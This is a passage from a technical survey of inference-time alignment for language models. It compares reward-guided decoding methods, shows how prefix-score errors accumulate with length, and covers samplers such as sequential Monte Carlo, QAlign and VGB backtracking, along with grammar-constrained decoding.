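The alternative is to train a model on prefixes from the start. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD), introduced by Deng and Raffel in 2023, distils a full-response reward model into one that reads from left to right. As Rashid and colleagues describe it, training minimises a cumulative squared error over the prefixes of each response. Controlled decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues, uses a similar loss but gets its texts from rollouts, continuations that the base model writes. A full-response reward model scores each finished rollout, and the prefix scorer learns to predict that score.

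Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, write the loss for a response y as

loss = ½ · sum over prefixes of ( score(prefix) − r(x, y) )²

Predicting the average minimises squared error, so the ideal scorer under this loss predicts the average reward of the responses that share a prefix. With rollouts, the average is over the base model's own continuations, as in the definition of V, but it is an average of r rather than of exp(r/β). With texts from a fixed dataset, the average may include continuations that the base model would rarely write. However, as Rashid and colleagues point out, using rollouts requires generating new ones and training a new scorer for each new base model.

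Rashid and colleagues instead keep the Bradley–Terry loss and apply it to partial responses, in a method called PARGS. If annotators preferred one response to another, PARGS treats the first i tokens of the preferred response as better than the first i tokens of the other, for every length i. Some of these labels are wrong, since a good response can begin badly. With unlimited data, though, σ of the difference between two prefix scores is the probability that a response with the first prefix is preferred to a response with the second. In practice, they train on a random sample of prefixes. A sample 1.5 times the size of the original dataset gave an average reward of 2.32, compared with 1.64 for a sample the same size as the dataset, and larger samples brought no clear gain beyond that.

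The table applies these scores to the two-token example. It assumes perfect training, with comparisons between responses drawn from the base model.

| Prefix score | Chance of "a" | Share ending in "d" |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.80 | 0.180 |
| Reward only at the last token | 0.80 | 0.580 |
| Comparisons of partial responses | 0.64 | 0.645 |
| Average reward | 0.62 | 0.650 |
| Value function | 0.59 | 0.664 |

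In this case, any sensible score for the first token recovers most of what the last-token reward misses. The bottom three rows would differ more with stronger steering or more varied rewards.

### A ratio of two policies

PARGS does not sample from π\* even with perfect training, and Rashid and colleagues prove what it does instead. For each length i, one can treat the first i tokens as if they were a full response and solve the RLHF problem for them. The solution is a separate policy (a distribution over texts) for each length:

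π_i(prefix) ∝ π_ref(prefix) · exp(w · r(x, prefix))

The next-token probability in PARGS is proportional to the longer prefix's probability under π_i divided by the shorter prefix's probability under π_(i−1). This ratio would be an ordinary conditional probability if both terms came from the same policy, but they don't, because dropping the last token from texts drawn from π_i does not give the distribution π_(i−1).

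In the two-token example, the policy for one token starts with "a" 64 percent of the time, while the policy for two tokens, π\*, does so 59 percent of the time. PARGS chooses the first token by the one-token policy and the second by a ratio that involves both policies, so no single RLHF solution describes its output.

Rashid and colleagues accept this as a trade-off. Computing the exact conditional probabilities of π\* requires the exponentially large sums, and full-response scores have the defect they identified in ARGS. They also argue that no prefix length is a better basis than another for defining the right policy. That argument is less convincing when people read and judge only the finished response, because the reward for full responses then clearly takes priority.

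### How well the remedy works

The main test of PARGS used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries. The base model was GPT2-large, which has fewer than 1 billion parameters. A full-response reward model, different from the one that steered PARGS, scored 100 summaries per method.

| Method | Average reward ± standard error |
|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | −0.11 ± 0.28 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 ± 0.33 |
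| DPO | 0.81 ± 0.26 |
| ARGS | 1.57 ± 0.21 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 ± 0.20 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.2 ± 0.19 |
| PARGS | 2.36 ± 0.20 |
| PPO | 2.41 ± 0.23 |

PARGS improves on ARGS by a margin that is large relative to the standard errors, and the improvement holds when both methods choose tokens greedily. GPT-4 preferred the PARGS summary to the ARGS summary 73 percent of the time. The differences among PARGS, PPO and best-of-10 are within the standard errors, though PARGS did better than best-of-10 in a test that compared the methods prompt by prompt. DPO's low score is odd, given that Rafailov and colleagues found its summaries at least as good as PPO's, and may be due to a poor training run.

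PARGS's advantage shrank with larger models. On HH-RLHF dialogue with Llama-2-7b, PARGS had an average reward of −0.88 ± 0.19 and was significantly better only than top-k sampling. Best-of-10 reached 0.17 ± 0.18, and GPT-4 judged DPO's response better than PARGS's 59 percent of the time. The reward model here was about 20 times smaller than the base model, which may have limited the quality of the scores. On UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, Zephyr-7B with PARGS scored 0.21 ± 0.09, compared with 0.01 ± 0.12 for ARGS and 1.15 ± 0.08 for best-of-10. In 20 comparisons by human raters on the same dataset, PARGS beat ARGS 45 percent of the time and tied 50 percent.

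Rashid and colleagues also tested English-to-German translation with Gemma-2b, using human corrections as the winning texts. They scored the translations with BLEU, which counts overlaps with a reference translation. Greedy decoding scored 31.7 ± 3.6, ARGS 29.4 ± 3.4 and greedy PARGS 33.2 ± 3.5. This is the order we would expect from the critique, but the error ranges overlap.

To measure diversity, they generated 10 responses to each of 50 prompts and computed the ROUGE-L overlap between them, where a lower score means more varied text. PARGS scored 0.203 ± 0.008, DPO 0.206 ± 0.006 and top-k sampling 0.230 ± 0.011. PARGS was about as diverse as DPO and more diverse than top-k sampling.

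### Autoregressive reward models

GenARM, the method of Xu and colleagues, builds token scores into the reward model itself. Its reward model has the architecture of a language model and outputs a probability π_r for every possible next token. The reward of a response is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, and training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the sums, with ordinary comparisons between full responses. The decoder then samples by the rule

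π(token | prefix) ∝ π_ref(token | prefix) · π_r(token | prefix)^(1/β)

One call to the reward model scores the whole vocabulary, so GenARM needs no cutoff at k candidates.

Xu and colleagues prove that restricting rewards to sums of log-probabilities doesn't exclude any π\* that an unrestricted reward could produce. For any reward, there is a π_r whose log-probability differs from the reward only by a constant for each prompt, and such constants leave π\* unchanged.

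The theorem is about scores for full responses, but the decoder rescales its probabilities at every token. In the two-token example, a π_r that matches the reward perfectly gives equal probability to "ad" and "bd", and equal probability to "ac" and "bc". It therefore gives "a" and "b" 0.5 each, and the decoder leaves the first token unsteered. With the weight that makes "d" nine times as favourable as "c", the share of responses ending in "d" is 0.58, the same as when the reward arrives only at the last token. This happens because π_r weighs all continuations equally, whereas V weighs them by how likely the base model is to write them. Another π_r would produce exactly π\*, but full-response comparisons don't select it. The example shows that the theorem can't guarantee success, but it doesn't predict failure in practice, because real reward models start from a trained language model and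 never fit perfectly.

On HH-RLHF with 7-billion-parameter models, GenARM scored 51 percent against DPO, 69 percent against ARGS and 57 percent against CARDS, counting ties as half a win. Xu and colleagues then used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide models of up to 70 billion parameters, much larger than those in most of this literature. At 70 billion, GenARM closed more than 70 percent of the gap between the base model and a DPO-trained version of the same size. It also beat best-of-16 at every size. ARGS responses often became gibberish as they grew longer.

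Several successors keep the rule and change the reward model. GenARM can balance goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness by multiplying in one π_r for each, with adjustable exponents. *PARM* (2025) replaces the separate reward models with one whose parameters adapt to the chosen balance, and *UniARM* (2026) also aims to use a single model for several objectives. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, apply the rule to models that answer questions about images. They build comparisons without annotators, taking the losing answer from the original image and merging the model's answers to several altered copies of it into the winning one. Their method also translates scores between vocabularies by re-encoding the reward model's most probable tokens for the base model. With LLaVA-1.5 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, they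 report gains of up to 8.6 percent on MMVet, a general test, and 6.7 percent on POPE, a test for hallucinated objects.

In *LLMdoctor*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) object to learning token scores from one judgment per response, because training can raise a winning response's total by rewarding neutral words such as "and" or "the", which weakens the signal from the words that matter. They instead prompt the base model once to be helpful and once to be unhelpful, and measure how much the probability of each token in the training responses differs between the two prompts. Tokens whose probability changes little get no reward. The others get a positive reward in preferred responses and a negative one in rejected responses, and a small model learns from these rewards to guide the large one. On HH-RLHF, the method scored 62 percent against GenARM and 61 percent against DPO, with GPT-4o as the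 judge and ties counted as half.

Shen and colleagues also claim that GenARM makes a large model converge on imitating its small reward model. The formula implies this only when steering is very strong, because the factor from π_r then outweighs the base model's probabilities. At moderate strength, both factors affect which token is chosen.

### Scores from the difference between two models

A fine-tuned model also provides token scores. If the model has reached π\*, the exact rule implies that dividing its probability for a token by the original model's gives V(prefix + token)/V(prefix), the factor a decoder needs. In the two-token example, the ratios are 0.59/0.8 = 0.74 for "a" and 0.41/0.2 = 2.05 for "b", in the same proportion as 1.8 and 5. Liu and colleagues call the logarithm of this ratio an implicit value function. They compute it from a small model before and after DPO and use it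 to steer a larger one. The ratio then reflects how the small model would continue the text, and the large model may continue it differently.

They compared the implicit value function with an explicit one, a scorer trained on prefixes with the squared loss. The base models were versions of GPT-2 with up to 1.5 billion parameters, while the scoring models had only 124 million. When they used the scores to adjust individual tokens, the implicit function clearly improved the sentiment of film reviews and the explicit one had little effect. When they used the scores to rank blocks of several tokens, the explicit function did better. This agrees with Li, Wang and colleagues' claim that scores for longer pieces are more reliable, but the explicit scorer was trained on prefixes, so the result doesn't test the claim for ordinary reward models.

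Integrated value guidance uses implicit values to sample tokens and explicit values to decide which blocks to keep. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, it raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for response length, from 19.5 to 26.5 percent for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 25.6 to 33.8 percent for the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct.

*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) applies a similar comparison to system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model. It runs the base model with the real system prompt and again with a neutral one, and uses the change in each token's logit as a score. It then adds a learned reward from a small module that reads the base model's internal states, and chooses greedily among the top 10 tokens. On a benchmark that rates adherence to system prompts from 1 to 5, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 3.25 unaided, 3.19 with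 ARGS, 3.74 with GenARM and 3.95 with SyRuP. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SyRuP's lead over GenARM was smaller, at 4.32 to 4.18. Most of the gain on the Qwen model came from the comparison of prompts, which needs no reward model. That comparison alone scored 3.68, while the learned reward alone scored 3.43.

### Learning the value function from preferences

PITA, by Bobbili and colleagues, is meant to estimate the exact value function without a separate reward model. From a given prefix, the base model samples several completions and generates one greedily, and a judge compares each sample with the greedy completion. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that a sample wins equal the difference in reward between the two completions, so they can replace the reward in the formula for V. In practice, PITA learns the average probability of winning and converts that average to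 log-odds, which again puts an average inside the exponential.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PITA raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 69.1 to 77.1 percent. Q#, an earlier method that learns the exact value function, reached 78.4 percent and changed the model less, with a KL divergence from the base model of 2.65, against 6.15 for PITA. But Q# had the advantage of learning from labels of correct and incorrect answers. When it used a reward model learned from preferences instead, its accuracy fell to 67.2 percent, below that of the unsteered model.

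Bobbili and colleagues also tested a puzzle in which the model sees a graph with several paths leading out from a centre and must write the path to a given end point. If it picks the wrong first node, it can't recover. A GPT-2 model that had learned to follow an arbitrary path solved 33 percent of the puzzles with three paths. Training it further with DPO lowered this to zero, while controlled decoding, Q# and PITA each solved more than 98 percent. Controlled decoding did slightly better than Q# (99.5 against 98.6 percent), even though its scores estimate the average reward rather than the average of exp(r/β). On this task, having a reliable score at the first token mattered far more than which of the two averages the score approximated.

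## How small scoring errors build up, and samplers that correct them

A decoder with the exact value of every prefix samples from π\*. In practice these values are estimates, and a response of several hundred tokens depends on several hundred of them. Whether a decoder can still sample from π\* depends on how errors in these estimates accumulate and whether extra computation can correct them.

### Rejection sampling and coverage

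Whole-response rejection sampling doesn't score prefixes, so it avoids these errors and remains exact at any length. Its weakness is the number of draws it needs. The expected number equals the largest value of π\*(y)/π_ref(y) over all responses y, which Rohatgi and colleagues call the sequence-level coverage coefficient.

This ratio is the product of one ratio per token, so it can grow exponentially with length. If π\* makes every token of some response 1.5 times as probable as the base model does, the sampler needs on average at least 58 draws for a 10-token response and about 4 · 10^17 for a 100-token one. If the values are exact, a sampler can instead accept or reject one token at a time. If no token's ratio exceeds 1.5, it then needs on average at most 1.5 proposals per token, or 150 for a 100-token response.

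Rohatgi and colleagues, like Foster and colleagues, prove a lower bound showing that whole-response methods can't avoid this much computation in the worst case. In their construction, the base model writes random binary strings, and a randomly chosen fraction 10/C of the strings earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. When exp(1/β) equals C, the rewarded strings make up more than 90 percent of π\*. A sampler that checks the rewards of only C/40 strings has at most a 25 percent chance of finding a rewarded one. If it finds none, its results are the same as if no string earned a reward.

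### The distribution of best-of-N

Best-of-N limits the cost by fixing the number of draws, but it samples from a different distribution. It returns y if y is among the N draws and no other draw scores higher. If no two responses have the same reward, the probability of this is

P_N(y) = F(y)^N − (F(y) − π_ref(y))^N

where F(y) is the base model's probability of writing a response that scores no higher than y. A long response has a tiny probability of its own, and the formula is then close to N · F(y)^(N−1) · π_ref(y). In place of the factor exp(r/β)/Z in π\*, best-of-N has a factor that depends only on the response's rank. With 16 draws, this factor is 16 for the best responses and 0.0005 for one of median quality.

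Best-of-N can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most N, because it can only return a response that it drew. Its KL divergence from the base model is therefore at most log N, and for N = 16 it is about 1.8 nats. If π\* lies 20 nats from the base model, best-of-N needs at least e^20 draws (about 485 million) to move that far.

### An error that grows with length

Token-level sampling avoids these enormous numbers of draws, but it needs a value for every prefix. One of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples shows what can happen when the values are slightly wrong. The base model writes H letters, choosing A, B or C with equal probability each time, and the rule is that C must not appear. Under π\*, each letter is A or B with equal probability. The true value of a prefix of h letters without a C is (2/3)^(H−h), the chance that the remaining letters also avoid C.

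The estimated value is correct except when the prefix ends in A, where it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε. The decoder then never writes C, and it writes A with probability

(1 + ε)/(2 + ε)

For an ε of 0.1, the probability of an A at each step is 52.4 percent instead of 50. The expected number of A's is too high by about εH/4, which grows in proportion to the length H. The standard deviation of that number is √H/2, which grows more slowly, so the excess becomes easier to detect as the text gets longer.

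The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of responses. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Here it grows like ε√H until it approaches 1. The table uses ε = 0.1.

| Length H | Expected A's under π\* | Expected A's from the decoder | Total variation distance |
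|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 523.8 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

The decoder's strings all obey the rule, so the problem doesn't show up in the reward, but the output is less varied than it should be. Strings with no more A's than B's make up at least half of π\*, but at a length of 10,000 the decoder writes each of them at least 85,000 times less often than it should. In ordinary text, a scorer that slightly overrates exclamation marks could similarly put too many of them in every long response.

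With graded rewards, the error also lowers the objective J. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the shortfall from π\* is at most 2Hβ · log(1 + ε), and in a variant of the three-letter task it does grow in proportion to H.

### A score that arrives one step late

Their other example has no random errors, only a delay. The base model writes H binary digits at random, and the reward is the fraction that are 1s. β is 1/H, so each additional 1 multiplies a response's weight by e. Under π\*, each digit is 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73 percent.

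Suppose the scorer gives each prefix the true value of that prefix without its last digit. These scores are all within a factor of 2 of the true values. But extending a prefix by a zero or by a one gives the same score, so the decoder chooses between them with equal probability, just like the base model. The average reward stays at 0.5 instead of rising to 0.73, and the objective is 0.12 below its maximum at every length.

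Rashid and colleagues described a more extreme delay, in which the whole reward arrives with the last token. Even a delay of one token removes the steering. Right after each digit, the late score shows whether that digit was a good choice, but a decoder that only moves forward can't go back and change it.

### Why consistent scores avoid the problem

True values have a property that both faulty scores lack. The value of a prefix equals the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

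V(prefix) = sum over tokens of π_ref(token | prefix) · V(prefix + token)

A score with this property is called consistent. At every step, the decoder divides by the sum on the right-hand side. If the score is consistent, this sum equals the score of the current prefix, which was a factor in the previous step, so the two cancel. Otherwise, a factor of V(prefix) divided by the sum remains. In the three-letter task with an ε of 0.1, this factor is 1.048 after an A and 0.952 after a B, and the probability of the whole string includes one such factor for nearly every letter.

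A consistent score that is wrong is still the exact value function of some other target, and the decoder samples exactly from that target. If the scores are within a factor of 1 + ε of the true values, the total variation distance between the decoder's distribution and π\* is at most √(2 · log(1 + ε)), whatever the length.

The implicit value functions of Liu and colleagues are consistent by construction, because multiplying the original model's probabilities by the ratio of fine-tuned to original probabilities gives the fine-tuned probabilities, which sum to one. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why implicit value functions steered individual tokens better than explicit ones. This explanation is incomplete, because the sum is guaranteed to equal one only when the decoder steers the original model, and Liu and colleagues also steered larger models.

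### Resampling partial responses

Scorers trained by regression have no reason to be consistent, so other methods correct the errors during sampling. Sequential Monte Carlo does this with a population of partial responses, called particles. Zhao and colleagues apply a version called twisted sequential Monte Carlo to language models, in which a "twist function" scores the prefixes. The ideal twist function is the value function. With K particles, the algorithm works as follows:

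1. Extend each particle by one token, drawn from a proposal distribution q.
2. Give each particle the weight [π_ref(token)/q(token)] · [score(longer prefix)/score(shorter prefix)].
3. Draw K particles from the current K, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Promising particles are often copied, and poor ones tend to disappear.
4. At the last token, use exp(r/β) as the score of the longer prefix, and pick one finished response in proportion to the weights.

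The proposal can be the base model or the token-level steered decoder. Zhao and colleagues prove that the steered decoder minimises the variance of the weights at each step. With this proposal, the weight is the sum from the consistency equation divided by the score of the current prefix. This is the inverse of the factor that an inconsistent score leaves, so resampling corrects for it. With consistent scores, all the weights are 1.

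In the earlier two-token example, token-level steering makes 58 percent of responses end in "d" if the score ignores the first token, while the target is 66.4 percent. The final weights are 1.8 for responses that begin with "a" and 5 for those that begin with "b". With two particles, the share ending in "d" rises to 61 percent, and with ten it reaches 65 percent. Because the final weights use the actual reward, the result approaches π\* as K grows even if the prefix scores are poor, though poor scores increase the number of particles needed.

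Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, give the first bound on that number that requires the scores to be accurate only on average. When the base model makes the proposals, they prove that

total variation distance ≤ H · √(C · (1 + D)/K)

where C is the largest ratio of π\* to the base model for a single token, and D measures the error of the scores. With perfect scores and a C of 2, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 at 100 tokens takes 2 million particles. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since this is only an upper bound on the error. But some growth is unavoidable with this algorithm. Even with perfect scores, the number of particles must grow at least in proportion to √H, because the particles compete for places at every step and good ones disappear by chance.

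Golowich and colleagues fix this defect by extending each particle with rejection sampling, so one particle is enough when the scores are perfect. They prove that when the scores are imperfect, any particle method that never uses later scores to revise earlier choices needs at least on the order of log H/log log H particles. Closing the gap between this lower bound and the H² in their guarantee is an open problem.

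With K particles, the method makes about K times as many model calls as writing one response, and it also needs K prefix scores at each step. The particles can run in parallel, so the method still takes only H sequential steps.

Golowich and colleagues measured the sampling error directly on a task whose target was the same model with a different prompt, so they could draw exact samples from the target. With Qwen3-0.6B, 32 particles and texts of up to 64 tokens, the error was larger when the scores were less accurate. More particles reduced the error, and the method came closer to the target than best-of-N. They also tested the method on MATH500, a set of math problems, with a base model of about 1 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter scorer. With 32 particles, it was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems.

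The gain in mathematics may not come from better sampling. On ten of the problems, Golowich and colleagues made the scorer's probabilities sharper or flatter, and scores further from the true values often led to more correct answers. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively, but also remove some correct ones. This suits a user who needs one correct answer, but not one who wants samples from π\*.

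### Revising finished responses

*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) avoids prefix scores altogether. Its method, QAlign, applies Markov chain Monte Carlo to complete responses. At each step, it picks a random position in the current response, keeps the text before it and has the base model rewrite the rest. It then scores the new response and accepts it with probability

min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β))

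apart from a correction when the two responses differ in length. The base model's probabilities do not appear in this rule because they cancel when the base model itself writes the proposal. The sampler always accepts an improvement. With the β of the two-token example, it accepts a response that scores one point lower one time in nine. If it rejects the new response, it keeps the old one.

The chain converges to π\* from any starting response, and no prefix errors accumulate. But the convergence theorem doesn't give the number of steps needed, and *Sample, Don't Search* acknowledges that keeping the text before the chosen position limits how fast the chain explores. To change the opening words, the sampler must pick a position near the start and rewrite almost everything. It may then reject the new text, because many earlier steps may have improved the response it would replace. The lower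 bound of Rohatgi and colleagues also applies, because it counts reward evaluations and QAlign evaluates only whole responses.

Rewriting from a random position regenerates half of the response on average. A chain of 100 steps therefore generates about as much text as 50 full responses and needs 100 reward scores. The steps must run one after another, but best-of-50 can generate all its responses at once.

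Related methods change the target distribution or the amount of text revised at a time. According to *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (2026), Faria and colleagues use the same kind of accept-or-reject step with a target defined by a quality metric, while Karan and Du sample from the base model's distribution raised to a power, which requires no reward model. The paper's own method, for models that process images as well as text, revises one block at a time and uses retrieved examples to reduce the computation needed for long responses.

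### Backtracking

VGB, the method of Rohatgi and colleagues, keeps the prefix scores but lets the decoder delete tokens. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree, in which each prefix branches into its one-token extensions, and takes a random walk on this tree. At each step, it stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it chooses among these moves in proportion to their weights:

- deleting the last token, with weight V(prefix)
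- adding a given token, with weight π_ref(token | prefix) · V(prefix + token)

Here V is the estimated value. The weights for adding a token are the same as in token-level steering, so the only real change is the option to delete. In the binary example with the late score, when the walk moves, it deletes the last digit 65 percent of the time if that digit is a zero and 41 percent of the time if it is a one. It therefore keeps more ones than zeros, although the score doesn't help it choose which digit to add.

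In the long run, the walk moves from a prefix to a given extension as often as it moves back, and the rate of both moves is proportional to π_ref(extension) · V(extension), where π_ref is the probability of the whole extended prefix. A finished response connects to only one other prefix, so the walk correctly visits it in proportion to π_ref(y) · exp(r/β), as long as its score is the actual reward. Errors in the scores of shorter prefixes change how much time the walk spends on those prefixes, but not the proportions among finished responses. Rohatgi and colleagues adapted this idea from a 1989 algorithm by Sinclair and Jerrum, which turns approximate counts of a problem's solutions into nearly uniform samples of them.

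If every prefix score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, the walk needs about H² · (1 + ε)^4 steps to come close to π\*, ignoring logarithmic factors. Larger scoring errors require more steps, but the final accuracy no longer gets worse with length. The walk may have only about a 1/H chance of stopping at a finished response, so repeating it until it does brings the total to about H³ steps. Making the walk stay longer at finished responses lowers the total to about H², which Rohatgi and colleagues think may be a fundamental limit for algorithms of this kind. For 100 tokens, H² is 10,000 steps and H³ is a million, compared with 100 for ordinary decoding. The steps run one after another, and each requires scores for many candidate tokens.

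### Tests of VGB

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first finished response. This saves time but can bias the output, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

The first experiments tested whether trained scorers make the errors in the two examples. On the three-letter task with 5 to 10 letters, VGB came closer to π\* than token-level steering did, and its advantage grew with length. For the late score, the task was designed so that every fourth or fifth digit depends on whether the sum of the digits just before it is odd or even, and a response earns a reward only if all these digits are zero. A neural network easily learns to recognise a wrong digit once it appears, but learns to predict one much more slowly, so the trained scores arrived late. After the early stages of training, VGB took less time than token-level steering to find a rewarded response.

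The next task was to complete strings of matching brackets. A small base model, trained mostly on square brackets, had to continue a prefix of round brackets with 17 more tokens. The table shows the results for 3,000 completions per method.

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-level steering | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
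| Best of 8 candidates at every token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB was far more accurate than token-level steering without losing variety. Choosing the best candidate at every token also gave accurate output, but it was repetitive. Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, which cuts the number of steps by a factor of five. In a separate comparison, VGB matched the positions of the opening brackets under π\* more closely than token-level steering did on all 12 prefixes, but the version with momentum was no better than token-level steering.

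VGB compares less favorably with whole-response rejection sampling, which is exact. On the same 12 prefixes, rejection sampling needed between 276 and 981 steps on average and VGB between 315 and 508, and rejection sampling never needed more than 2.3 times as many steps as VGB. For the prefix in the table, training the scorer also took 10,000 completions from the base model. At a success rate of 2.8 percent, about 280 of these would already have been correct. A larger advantage for VGB would require longer responses, or a scorer that works for many prompts.

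Results were mixed on a programming task in which Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, with one scorer for many prompts. VGB reproduced the distribution of test-case lengths better than token-level steering did, but the two methods were about equal on the types of data in the test cases and the number of distinct test cases. VGB was also more accurate when the scorer used an average of the base model's internal states over the whole prefix, but not when it used only the state at the last token. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that the last state mostly reflects recent tokens.

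The test closest to everyday use was the 32-token story without the letter "e", again with Qwen2.5-0.5B. The usual method, masking, removes forbidden tokens at each step and chooses among the rest. This can lead the model into words it can't finish properly. One masked response began "Vicky is having a party and wants to buy two hamburgars". VGB can delete the start of such a word. It needed no trained scorer for this test, because Rohatgi and colleagues scored the first h tokens as α^(H−h) if they contained no "e" and zero otherwise. A larger α makes the walk delete tokens more often.

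The experiment used five values of α from 0.1 to 0.5, and GPT-4o-mini compared 1,000 pairs of responses for coherence. It judged VGB's responses more coherent than masking's over a broad range of α, and a larger Qwen model also gave VGB's sentences a higher probability. VGB's advantage in probability grew as the length rose from 8 to 32 tokens, while its win rate rose only up to 16 tokens. VGB usually takes more steps than masking, but masking can get stuck when almost every likely next token contains an "e". One masked response of 16 tokens took 148,251 steps.

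The theorem can't explain this success. The base model's success rate of 0.0006 corresponds to a chance of about 0.79 per token. Even with an α of 0.5, the scores of the earliest prefixes are about a million times too low, which makes the theorem's bound on running time far too large to be useful. Backtracking evidently helps under much weaker conditions than the theorem requires, at least for short sentences.

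### What longer responses require

For long responses, it is hard to ensure that every prefix score is within a fixed factor of the true value. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a second guarantee, which requires only that the ratio of estimated to true value, and its inverse, be close to 1 on average over prefixes from π\*. The bound on the number of steps then rises to about H^5. The guarantee is also weaker. For most responses from π\*, it ensures only that VGB's probability is lower than π\*'s by at most a factor that can grow in proportion to H. A user who only wants a high reward can make up for this with best-of-N, choosing among a number of VGB responses that grows with H.

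Standard training does not guarantee even this average condition. Scorers usually learn from text that the base model writes, so they are accurate on average for that text. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which the average relative error on the base model's text is exponentially small, yet the scores contain no information about a response that has at least half the probability under π\*. The base model almost never writes that response, so the error there barely affects the average. Without access to the actual rewards, no algorithm can recover the missing information.

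Given the actual reward and unlimited computation, rejection sampling, sequential Monte Carlo, QAlign and VGB can all sample from π\* as closely as desired. There is no evidence that this is practical for long responses. The experiments that measured closeness to the target used texts of at most 64 tokens, and the mathematics test measured only whether answers were correct.

One way to reduce the number of steps is to add a whole block of text at each step. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, for example, allows each step of sequential Monte Carlo to be a sentence. If each step adds 50 tokens, a 500-token response takes only 10 steps, and H² falls from 250,000 to 100. But the ratio between π\* and the base model for each step is then a product over 50 tokens. If π\* makes each token in a block 1.02 times as probable as the base model does, the ratio for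 the block is only 2.7. If it makes each token 1.5 times as probable, the ratio is more than 600 million, and the sampler has the same difficulty with one block that rejection sampling has with a whole response.

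## Constraint satisfaction: graded preferences and hard rules

"Satisfying a constraint" can mean at least four things. The table shows what each one means for harmless answers and for files in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. A single missing bracket makes a JSON file unreadable.

| Meaning | Harmless answers | Valid JSON | Can a finite β deliver it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher average score | Answers are less harmful on average than the base model's | More files are readable | Yes, if the base model's responses differ in score |
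| Average cost below a limit | The average harm score stays under a set value | At most 2 percent of all files fail | Yes, if the base model can write responses that cost little enough |
| High probability that each output complies | For every prompt, at least 99.9 percent of answers are harmless | For every request, the file is valid with a probability of at least 99.9 percent | Yes, but the β required depends on the prompt |
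| Every output complies | No answer is ever harmful | No file ever fails | No, unless the base model never fails |

For every finite reward, exp(r/β) is above zero, so any response that the base model can write keeps some probability under π\*. No finite β can therefore guarantee compliance unless violations receive a reward of minus infinity.

A high probability of compliance is possible, but it depends on how often the base model already complies. If that happens with probability p, and the reward is 1 for compliance and 0 for a violation, then under π\*

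share that complies = p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

In the two-token example, 18 percent of the base model's responses end in "d". Raising that to 99 percent requires an exp(1/β) of 451, or a β of about 0.16. For a prompt where the base model complies 0.06 percent of the time, as with the story without the letter "e", the same β raises compliance to only 21 percent.

A limit on average cost is weaker because it doesn't restrict how the failures are distributed. It can miss rare but severe failures, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. If one answer in a thousand has a cost of 10 and the others have a cost of 0, the average is only 0.01. Failures can also be concentrated in certain requests. With JSON, a 2 percent failure rate could come from a few kinds of request that fail every time.

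### Masking invalid tokens

For JSON and programming languages, a grammar defines exactly which strings are valid. Grammar-constrained decoding uses it at every step. A parser finds the tokens after which a valid completion still exists, and the decoder sets the probability of all others to zero, rescales the rest and draws from them. If the parser is exact and the decoder has room to finish, every output is valid. (A limit on length can still cut off a file before its last bracket.)

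Masking guarantees a valid response but samples from the wrong distribution. Suppose the two-token response must end in "d". Both first tokens can lead to a valid response, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2. It then forces "d" as the second token.

| Response | Masking | Base model conditioned on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| ad | 0.8 | 0.444 |
| bd | 0.2 | 0.556 |

The exact rule multiplies each token's probability by V, which for a hard rule is the probability that the base model will finish with a valid response. V is 0.1 after "a" and 0.5 after "b", but the mask uses 1 for both. The resulting distribution is 0.27 nats from the correct one.

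In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string that begins with 1. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1. It produced one about 90 percent of the time without the grammar, but only 30 percent of the time with masking. The model often began with a 0, and the mask then left 00000 as the only way to finish. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out the same case for a model that picks every digit at random. Each of the 17 valid strings should have probability 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

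### Learning from earlier samples

Park and colleagues correct the distortion with an algorithm called adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp). It starts as ordinary masking, with an estimated V of 1 for every valid prefix. After each sample, it works backwards through the response and replaces each prefix's estimate with the average of the estimates for its extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Invalid extensions count as zero. The estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them with enough samples.

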